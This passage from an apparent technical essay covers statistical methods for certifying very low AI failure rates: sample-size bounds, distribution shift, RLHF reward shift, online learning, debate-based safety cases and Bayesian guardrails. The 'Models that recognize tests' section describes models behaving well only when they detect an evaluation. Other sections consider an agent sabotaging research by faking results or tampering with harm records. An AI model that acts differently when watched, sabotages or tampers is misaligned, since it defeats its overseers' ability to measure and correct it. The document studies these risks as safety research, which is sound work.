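The rule of three applies to held-out examples. A developer who wants to use the training examples instead has to pay for having chosen the model after seeing them. As in the compression bounds, a model with a description length of $L(h)$ bits receives a share $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$ of the allowance for failure. Setting $e^{-pn}$ equal to that share gives the limit for a model with no training errors:

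$$R(h)\;\le\;\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The smallest safety judge has an 80-bit description, which gives a complexity term of 55.4. Adding 3.0 for 95 per cent confidence gives 58.4, so bounding the error rate at one in a million takes about 58 million training examples with no errors. The exact formula that Lamb and colleagues use would require about 75 million, because it also counts the bits that encode the file's length and has a larger confidence term.

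| Model | Description length | Examples for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, tested on held-out data | Not needed | 3 million |
| Smallest safety judge | 80 bits | 58 million |
| Zhu and colleagues' mathematics adapter | 7,726 bits | 5.4 billion |
| 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each | 14 billion bits | 9.7 million billion |

BeaverTails, the largest of the judges' benchmarks, has 300,567 training labels. Even a perfect score on all of them would only certify that an 80-bit judge's error rate is below about 1 in 5,100. A perfect score is also unrealistic, because annotators make mistakes. If they mislabel one example in 100, a judge that is always right has an empirical risk of 1 per cent, and the certified limit cannot be lower than that.

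### What software engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. A frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

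$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The program therefore has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. To conclude that it has an even chance of running for another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Prior evidence could shorten the test, but it would have to be almost as strong as the desired conclusion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. They would essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before they started. A development method's good record doesn't justify that belief. If the method has succeeded on all of $n$ similar projects, the expected probability that it succeeds on the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 92 per cent after ten successes. Formal proofs can contain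 errors, and they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings that may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all this evidence combined could not validate such high reliability in complex software.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for its first failure is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the common ones appear first and the rare ones take ever longer to find. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six bug fixes. If that trend continued, engineers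 would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Language models avoid part of this difficulty because a developer can run many copies quickly. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing could work for a system that receives inputs slowly. If it receives one input a month in use and engineers can test one in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. But they warned that checking an output may take much longer than producing it. The medicines assistant writes three million answers in three days of normal use, and the pharmacologists would need 125 working years to check them. A less capable reviewer would be faster, but its false positives and missed harms would limit what could be certified.

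A second safeguard helps less than one might expect. Suppose a dangerous draft reaches a user only if both a judge and a database check miss it, and each caught all 3,000 dangerous drafts in its own test. Each then has a miss rate of at most one in 1,000, but multiplying these limits to get one in a million is valid only if the misses are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result that does not assume independence. The chance that both safeguards miss a draft is at most the lower of their two miss rates, and the 6,000 tests without a miss limit that lower rate to 3/6,000, or one in 2,000.

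### Guarantees for language models

Two recent methods give guarantees about what happens when a language model answers the same prompt many times. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and multiplying the token probabilities along a branch gives the exact probability of that answer. The algorithm searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower limit on the total probability of harm, with no statistical uncertainty. The model's internal activations guide the search. If they guide it poorly, the limit is still correct but less informative.

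The search showed that a Llama 3.2 model, at one setting, had at least a 6 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request for bomb ingredients. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers. An answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list.

A lower limit on the probability of harm can prove a model unsafe but not safe. Nazeri and colleagues use the exact binomial formula to calculate upper limits, which range from 4 to 28 per cent. These limits are loose because the 1,000-token budget allowed only about 11 to 95 answers per test. The tree search would have to explore almost all of the tree to give a useful upper limit. To show that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, it would have to find harmless answers that account for 99.9999 per cent of the probability.

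A limit for one prompt is also weak evidence about others. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 1.5 in 1,000 chance for an ordinary paraphrase of it.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, give a guarantee that covers new prompts from the same source. They define the time to unsafe sampling, $T$, as the number of answers a model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. For each prompt $x$, they calculate a number $L(x)$ such that, for a new random prompt $X$,

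$$\Pr\big(T\ge L(X)\big)\;\ge\;90\%,$$

apart from a correction for the finite sample. The method has three steps.

1. Sample many answers to each training prompt, and train a model to predict how soon an unsafe one will appear.
2. Sample answers to a separate set of calibration prompts, up to a maximum number set for each prompt in advance.
3. Use these results to lower the predictions until the estimated share of prompts that produce an unsafe answer too early is at most 10 per cent. Prompts that had a smaller chance of full sampling receive more weight.

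With $n$ calibration prompts and a largest weight of $\gamma$, the correction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(2\gamma^2+5)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million answers with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and labelled them with a toxicity classifier. The observed share was close to the 90 per cent target. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, the correction at 95 per cent confidence is 3.2 points if $\gamma=1$ and 17.6 points if $\gamma=10$, so the guaranteed share is lower than the observed one.

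The guarantee holds even when answers to the same prompt depend on one another, as when a user keeps refining a request. But a large $L$ does not imply a low failure rate. If $L$ is 1,000 for every prompt, up to 10 per cent of prompts may still produce an unsafe answer sooner, possibly on the first try, so as many as 10 per cent of first answers could be unsafe. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million this way would mean raising the 90 per cent to 99.9999 per cent, which would again require the sample sizes in the first table. The 90 per cent is also an average over all prompts, so a developer cannot assume that it holds among the prompts with the highest values of $L$.

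### Estimates and forecasts

Other methods estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary sampling to detect, but they don't guarantee an upper limit. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behavior is much rarer than 1 in $n$, a sample of $n$ almost always contains no examples of it, so sampling can't reveal whether its probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

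Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample $k$ answers from it, and reweight them. If $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the original model, $q(y)$ is its probability under the unsafe version, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

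This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to get matching results, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. Ordinary tests had missed many of these risks. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

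The estimate is correct on average, but it can be far too low in a given case if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harm that the original does. To turn it into a guarantee, we would need a number $W$ such that $p(y)/q(y)$ is at most $W$ for every harmful answer $y$. Ordinary sampling can bound the unsafe version's harm probability, and the original's would then be at most $W$ times that bound. But $W$ would have to hold even for harmful answers that nobody has seen.

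*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate the chance of a very long answer, for example, a tester could find the length that 10 per cent of answers exceed, sample more prompts that produce answers at least that long, and repeat. Six such steps reach a probability of one in a million. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, it generates artificial prompts from another model's token representations, so its probabilities can be used to compare models under the same conditions but don't estimate how often users would see the behavior.

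Parulekar and Liu compared such estimators on small language models, for outputs with known probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Some methods often returned zero for the rarest outputs, and another tended to overestimate their probabilities. Their own method was less biased, but the overestimating method did better when they penalized underestimates heavily. A cautious developer might prefer that method, though it isn't guaranteed to overestimate every time.

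In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. They measure each query's probability $p$ of producing a given behavior, then look at the ten queries with the highest $p$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest $p$ among $n$ queries, $-\ln(-\ln p)$ should rise linearly with $\ln n$.

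For example, suppose $p$ is one in a million for the most dangerous of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the most dangerous of 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it reaches 4.1 for the most dangerous of 100,000, a probability of 1.7 per cent.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the most dangerous query's probability were too low 34 per cent of the time. A developer who treated these forecasts as upper limits would be wrong about one time in three, compared with at most one in twenty for a 95 per cent certificate. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in deployment.

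### Worst groups and weighted costs

A low overall failure rate can hide a high one in a small group. If 1 per cent of questions concern children, an overall limit of 0.1 per cent allows the assistant to fail on 10 per cent of them. The developer can instead certify every group separately and split the allowance for failure equally. With $K$ groups and no failures among the $n_g$ examples from group $g$, the limit for that group is

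$$\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n_g}.$$

Setting an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate in each of 20 groups takes about 6,000 answers per group, or 120,000 in total, compared with 3,000 for the overall rate. These limits cover the worst of the named groups and any mixture of them, but not a dangerous subgroup that nobody thought to separate, such as children with kidney disease.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies two groups in this way when choosing instructions for a judge. It first uses malicious examples to find instructions with an acceptably low miss rate, then benign examples to limit false alarms. The two samples are independent, so the benign examples are still fresh data after the first step narrows the list.

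Certifying a judge separately on dangerous drafts reduces the sample needed to rule out rare failures, but that sample is hard to collect. If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous and the judge misses at most one in 1,000 of those, then at most one draft in a million is both dangerous and missed. Showing that the miss rate is this low takes 3,000 dangerous drafts. These have to be a random sample of the assistant's own dangerous drafts, so finding them would mean checking about three million drafts.

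A cost-weighted loss weights each error by its severity instead of counting all errors equally. If the worst failure has loss $C$ and a test of $n$ answers finds no errors, the expected loss per answer is at most $3C/n$. Suppose a needless delay has a loss of 1 and a dangerous answer has a loss of one million. Limiting the expected loss to 1 per answer then takes three million answers without an error, the same number needed to limit the failure rate to one in a million. Such a certificate could establish that the assistant has a lower average loss than the service it replaces, but it would still allow about one dangerous answer a day at a million answers a day. Without a maximum loss, no sample can limit the average, because a failure too rare to appear in the test could be arbitrarily severe.

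The developer can also lower the expected cost by having the assistant withhold its riskiest answers. On a scale where no answer costs more than 1, let $\mu$ be the average cost of all answers and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable average for those the assistant sends. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that the assistant must withhold at least a share

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

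of its answers. Reducing the average cost from 1 per cent of the maximum to 0.1 per cent means withholding at least 0.9 per cent of answers. The assistant can achieve that minimum only if at least 0.9 per cent of answers have the maximum cost and it withholds only answers with that cost. Even then, the pharmacologists would have to check about 3,000 of the remaining answers, and find nothing wrong, to certify the lower figure.

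## When the inputs change after certification

Even if the developer spent years collecting enough labels to certify a failure rate of one in a million, the certificate would cover only the distribution from which the labeled examples were drawn. New drugs, new wordings and further training of the assistant all change that distribution.

### Inputs that become more common

Let $D$ be the certified distribution, $D'$ the new one, and $e(x)$ the chance that the model errs on input $x$. Suppose that the correct labels stay the same and that no input is more than $W$ times as common under $D'$ as under $D$. The new risk $R'$ is then

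$$R'=\sum_x D'(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x D(x)\,\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}\,e(x)\;\le\;W R.$$

If no kind of question becomes more than twice as common, a certified error rate of 1 per cent can rise to at most 2 per cent. But for an input that could not occur under $D$, such as a question about a drug that did not yet exist, the ratio of new to old frequency is infinite, so the old certificate gives no limit on the error. To get one, the developer needs either new labels or a further assumption, like the one behind disagreement discrepancy.

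### Choosing the best of many answers

The developer can also cause a shift even if the questions stay the same. Suppose the assistant writes $n$ drafts for each question and sends the one that scores highest under a model trained on the reviewer's grades. A draft can be sent only if it is among the $n$, which has a probability of at most $n$ times its chance of appearing in a single attempt. So $W$ is at most $n$, and the error rate can grow up to $n$-fold. If 1 per cent of single drafts are dangerous, the bound for the best of 100 is 100 per cent, so it provides no guarantee.

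The exact worst case is slightly better. If every dangerous draft outscores every safe one, the assistant sends a dangerous draft whenever at least one of the 100 is dangerous, which happens with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent. The score may be wrong about only 1 per cent of drafts, but selection favors those drafts. If the score instead ranked dangerous drafts last, selection would remove nearly all the danger. The developer can't tell from a certificate for single drafts which of these will happen. The developer can instead certify the whole system by having pharmacologists label the answers it selects for a fresh sample of questions.

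### A limit based on KL divergence

The ratio $W$ depends on the one input whose frequency grows most. The KL divergence averages over all inputs, so it can give a useful limit even when a few rare inputs become much more common. To derive the limit, divide the inputs into those on which the model errs and those on which it does not. The KL divergence between $D'$ and $D$ is then the sum of two parts: the divergence between the two error rates, and a weighted average of the divergences within the two groups. The second part cannot be negative, so

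$$\mathrm{kl}(R'\,\|\,R)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D).$$

For a certified error rate of 1 per cent and a divergence of one nat, the largest possible $R'$ is about 36 per cent, since $0.36\ln 36+0.64\ln(0.64/0.99)\approx 1.01$. The table gives the limit for other cases.

| Divergence | Certified at 1% | Certified at 0.1% | Certified at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
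| 0.1 nats | 8.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 22% | 9.5% |
| 3 nats | 77% | 53% | 26% |

A much stricter certificate adds little protection against a change in inputs. Lowering the certified rate from 1 per cent to one in a million takes 10,000 times as many labels, but if the inputs shift by one nat, the upper limit on the rate falls only from 36 to 9.5 per cent.

These limits are the best possible for a given divergence, because a shift that makes every error more common by the same factor reaches them. Selecting the best of $n$ drafts is a milder shift. If no two drafts have the same score, its divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is about one nat for $n=6$. The exact worst-case error rate for six drafts is only 5.9 per cent.

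### Training against a learned reward

Developers often train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the assistant close to a reference model, usually the version before this training. This penalty limits the same quantity as the bound above.

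The divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 4 nats over 200 tokens, which is enough for the error rate to rise from 1 per cent to 93 per cent.

Training against a flawed reward can also produce the worst case. If $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference model's answers to a question are dangerous, and the reward model mistakenly gives these a reward of 1 and all others 0. With $\beta=0.25$, training makes each dangerous answer $e^4$ (about 55) times as likely relative to a safe one. Their share rises to 36 per cent, with a divergence from the reference model of about one nat.

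Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the value that a developer measures in this kind of training and the value under the true reward. The developer samples $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each. For every answer, $\ell$ is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Averaging $\ell$ gives the KL divergence, but developers often clip extreme values to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, written $\ell^\tau$. For a fixed model and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

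$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)+C\sqrt{L}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big|\ell-\ell^\tau\big|.$$

- The first term is sampling error. With 10,000 prompts, 4 answers to each, $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=5$, it is 0.044 at 95 per cent confidence.
- The second is the reward-shift error. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution it learned from, and $C=\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from that distribution.
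- The third is the error from clipping. Raising $\tau$ reduces it but increases the sampling error.

Using more prompts reduces only the first term, the sampling error. The coefficient $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so if the reward model's typical error is 0.1, the second term is at least 0.16 when the KL divergence is 1 nat and 0.74 when it is 4 nats. Tang and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes version for models chosen using the sample. It adds a complexity penalty to the sampling error and leaves the other two terms unchanged apart from averaging.

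They do not compute the bound for any real model in the main text, and doing so would be difficult. They acknowledge that $L$ usually can't be observed from preference labels, because it compares the learned reward with the true one. If the reviewer who supplies the preferences overlooks a drug interaction, $L$ includes that mistake however many preferences the developer collects. The bound is more useful as a guide to where errors come from. For example, collecting preferences on answers from the current model lowers $C$.

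### Testing in many environments

The developer could test the assistant in every environment where people might use it, instead of certifying one distribution and allowing for shifts. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that this can require a number of tests proportional to the number of environments. In the worst case, any method needs on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests to estimate the error rate in each of $m$ unrelated environments to within $\varepsilon$.

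The proof gives each environment its own input and uses a coin toss to set the error rate there slightly above or below one half. Tests in one environment give no information about the others, so each environment needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests to tell the two rates apart. Estimating only the worst environment's error rate is no easier, because any environment could be the worst.

Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound imply that about 670,000 labels are enough to estimate the error rate to within 1 percentage point in each of 20 hospitals, at 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 hospitals, the number rises to 53 million. Fewer labels are enough if the assistant makes almost no errors, but the developer still has to test every unrelated environment.

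Fewer tests are needed when the environments overlap. Suppose one distribution produces every input at least half as often as each environment does. The developer can then draw a single sample from it and reweight the results for each environment, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of $m$. Reweighting requires knowing how common each input is in every environment, which is realistic for hospitals with different proportions of known patient groups but not for future users.

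Wu and colleagues also consider claims that a model follows a rule on every input. A model could make all its errors on a few inputs that nobody tested. For broad classes of models, distinguishing a perfect model from one that errs on $M$ of $2^b$ possible inputs takes on the order of $2^b/M$ tests. With a billion possible inputs and 100 errors, that is about 10 million tests.

### Models that recognize tests

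A model that can distinguish tests from real use breaks the sampling assumption, even if the questions look the same to people. Suppose some cue appears in every test and never in real use. Real inputs then have zero probability under the test distribution, so both $W$ and the KL divergence are infinite. A model that behaved well only when it detected the cue could pass any number of tests. If it missed the cue in a tenth of tests and behaved in those as it does in real use, its failure rate in real use could be ten times the measured rate. The developer usually doesn't know how often the model recognizes a test.

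Evidence is growing that models recognize tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in the system card OpenAI published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. According to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model was aware of evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave worse outside it, but there is no longer a reason to assume that its test results carry over.

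The developer can avoid this problem by drawing the certification sample from real use and labelling the answers afterward. The certificate then covers only the period the sample came from, so the labelling has to continue.

### Limiting total mistakes

Online learning theory covers models that keep learning from labels while in use. It bounds their total number of mistakes without assuming that inputs come from a fixed distribution, and the simplest result holds even if an opponent chooses every input.

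Take a list of candidate judges, and give each candidate $h$ an initial weight of $2^{-L(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is its description length.

1. For each draft, follow the verdict with the greater total weight behind it.
2. When the correct label arrives, remove every candidate that was wrong.
3. Each mistake means that at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong verdict, so the total weight falls by at least half.
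4. If some candidate $h^*$ is always right, it keeps its weight of $2^{-L(h^*)}$. The total starts at no more than 1, so after $M$ mistakes it is at most $2^{-M}$, and therefore $M\le L(h^*)$.

If an 80-bit judge on the list is always right, this method makes at most 80 mistakes, however many drafts it sees and however the questions change. It needs correct labels only for drafts on which the remaining candidates disagree. If no candidate is perfect, a similar method with $N$ candidates makes, on average, at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ more mistakes over $T$ drafts than the best candidate. For $2^{80}$ candidates, this excess, called regret, is at most 5,300 mistakes in the first million drafts and 53,000 in the first 100 million, or about 0.5 and 0.05 per cent of drafts.

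These guarantees limit how many mistakes occur but not when they occur or how much harm they do. All 80 mistakes could be fatal, and the last could come after ten years without a mistake. The guarantees also depend on correct labels, because a method that learns from a reviewer's wrong grade may remove a candidate for being right.

### When single decisions matter little

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes when a limit on total mistakes is enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and if AI systems cannot corrupt their training or seize control before the next round of retraining corrects them. A change in the inputs may then cause errors while the system adapts, but those errors do little harm in total.

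Let $\rho$ be the largest difference in value that one decision can make, and let $k$ be the number of decisions before the model can learn from a new example. The aim is to achieve, over $T$ decisions, a total value within

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned model would achieve. Christiano's argument compares the two models one decision at a time. The cost of each decision is the value lost by making the actual choice instead of the aligned one, assuming that every later choice is aligned. Adding up these costs gives the total regret, and online training limits that sum.

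The limit on average regret shrinks as $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, so it is small only when $T$ is much larger than $k^2$. If the hidden constant is 1 and the medicines assistant learns from each answer within the next 1,000 answers, the limit is vacuous for the first million answers. After 100 million, it is a tenth of the largest possible loss. If the assistant answers a million questions a day and learns only from the previous day's answers, the limit stays vacuous for a trillion answers, or about 2,700 years.

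The argument assumes a perfect training objective, the part of the problem Christiano wanted to isolate. The regret bound also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects something similar to hold for networks as long as training can easily find the aligned model, but gives only a heuristic argument for this.

A poor objective can still be unsafe when stakes are low, because, as Christiano points out, a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. The medicines assistant doesn't clearly meet the low-stakes condition, since a single answer could kill someone. The developer could restrict it to questions where a mistake would do little harm and send the rest to a pharmacist.

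### A safety case based on debate

A safety case argues, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines online training with a method for improving the supervisor's judgment. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

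In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person or a model imitating one decides who wins. The debaters break the question into smaller ones, so the judge has to settle only a final, simpler point. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that honest answers win even when the judge couldn't have assessed the original question. The sketch makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
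2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the fourth claim, the developers have the agent work in an isolated data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then reset it. A separately trained checker examines the final paper in several debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes all of them. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible and argue that successful sabotage would take at least $Z$ bad actions.

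They give the total regret as $O(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T)$. When divided by $T$, the first term shrinks as training continues, but the second stays at $\rho\varepsilon'$. Online training can therefore remove errors caused by a change in the inputs, but not errors that the debate rewards.

A limit on the average error rate may also not be enough for the fourth claim. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 per cent and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is below one in a million. But an agent that made 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others would have the same average error rate. The developers would need evidence that errors aren't concentrated in some of the runs.

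The sketch demands less of human judges than direct grading does, but they still can't make too many systematic mistakes on the final questions. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts to establish. In experiments, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this hasn't carried over to cases with little or no such difference. The case also requires three other conditions:

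- The agent must not avoid trying strategies that training would reward. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.
- Debaters must not be able to win with false arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. A newer form of debate may prevent this, provided that small changes in the probabilities assigned to claims don't change the final answer.
- Decisions must be low-stakes. In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims both fail.

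Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for paying too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. Continued training addresses part of this criticism, but only if the labels stay reliable as the agent improves.

### Imitating a trusted demonstrator

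Another approach is to have the assistant imitate a trusted person and ask that person when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves guarantees for such an imitator in a world that never resets, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. It updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act, and keeps a model in its plausible set if the model's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all other models with at least as much weight. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to that action. Suppose the set contains three models, which assign "send" probabilities of 90, 80 and 70 per cent and assign the rest to "withhold". The imitator then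 sends with probability 70 per cent, withholds with probability 10 per cent, and asks the demonstrator in the remaining 20 per cent of cases.

If $w$ is the true model's prior weight, that model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. While it does, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Questions to the demonstrator also become rarer over time. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$,

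$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\theta_t^3\right]\;\le\;|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

In a toy experiment, the imitator chose the features of restaurants to recommend to a travel agency's three clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't fit their tastes. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in about 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit. The theoretical limit is far looser, with a right-hand side of about $2\times10^{50}$ for 531,441 equally weighted models, 17 actions and $\alpha=10^{-14}$.

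Cohen and colleagues' final theorem shows that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. But as an event's probability under the demonstrator shrinks, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks very slowly, roughly as a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. With the numbers from the toy example, the bound is informative only for events with probability below about $e^{-6\times10^{16}}$ under the demonstrator, even over a single step. The theorem therefore shows that safe imitation is possible in principle but does not provide a usable certificate.

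The results assume that the true model is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The developer must also be able to estimate that model's prior weight well enough to choose $\alpha$. The last theorem also assumes that the world responds the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action.

The demonstrator has to act safely and be available whenever the imitator queries them, but doesn't have to judge answers beyond their own ability. An assistant that imitates the reviewer would learn to overlook the same drug interaction. One that imitates a pharmacologist would be safer, but under the guarantee it could not become better than the pharmacologist.

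### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to harm itself. The proposed guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives a probability above a chosen threshold.

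The guarantee depends on the true theory remaining plausible. Let $P_0$ be its prior probability and $P_t$ its posterior probability after $t$ observations.

1. If the true theory generates the observations, the expected value of $1/P_t$ never increases, so it stays at or below $1/P_0$.
2. A version of Markov's inequality for sequences then limits the chance that $P_t$ ever falls below $\delta P_0$ to at most $\delta$.
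3. The guardrail selects plausible theories by the same rule, with the same fraction $\alpha$, that the imitator uses for models of the demonstrator. If $\alpha<\delta P_0$, this set always includes the true theory, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. The highest harm probability in the set is then an upper limit on the true one, for every action and at every time.

This proof doesn't require independent observations or a fixed distribution. If observations are independent and all theories make different predictions, the true theory eventually becomes the most likely one. In that case, Bengio and colleagues get a simpler bound, but it holds only after an unknown number of observations.

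This guarantee makes the guardrail cautious. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in 1,000, 95 per cent confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005, so even very unlikely theories can block an action. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten actions and the game ends in an explosion if the reward is too high. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, while with $\alpha$ near 1 it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the harm probability over all theories, a method that has no such guarantee.

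A limit on each action's probability of harm also has to account for how many actions the agent takes. In the same game, many episodes still ended in an explosion when the guardrail used the true theory and allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent probability of harm. If each of 25 actions independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 93 per cent.

The approach handles systematic mistakes in the labels cautiously. Suppose that under one theory the reviewer is right about a drug combination, and under another the combination is dangerous and the reviewer always overlooks the danger. Both theories predict the same grades, so the grades never change their relative plausibility. If the second theory starts with enough weight to stay in the set, the guardrail will block answers recommending the combination, even if the combination is harmless, until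 the developer gets evidence from another source.

This works only if the theories treat the grades as the reviewer's opinions. If they treat a "safe" grade as a direct observation that no harm occurred, each mistaken grade counts as evidence against the true theory. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for an agent that could tamper with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, the evidence supports theories about actual harm and theories about recorded harm equally. A cautious guardrail could therefore prevent the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

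The supervisor doesn't have to label every answer, but the developer needs some source of information about harm and a prior that includes the true theory. Nobody can yet calculate the posteriors for a realistic set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate them. They acknowledge that the agent might then learn to exploit errors in the approximation.
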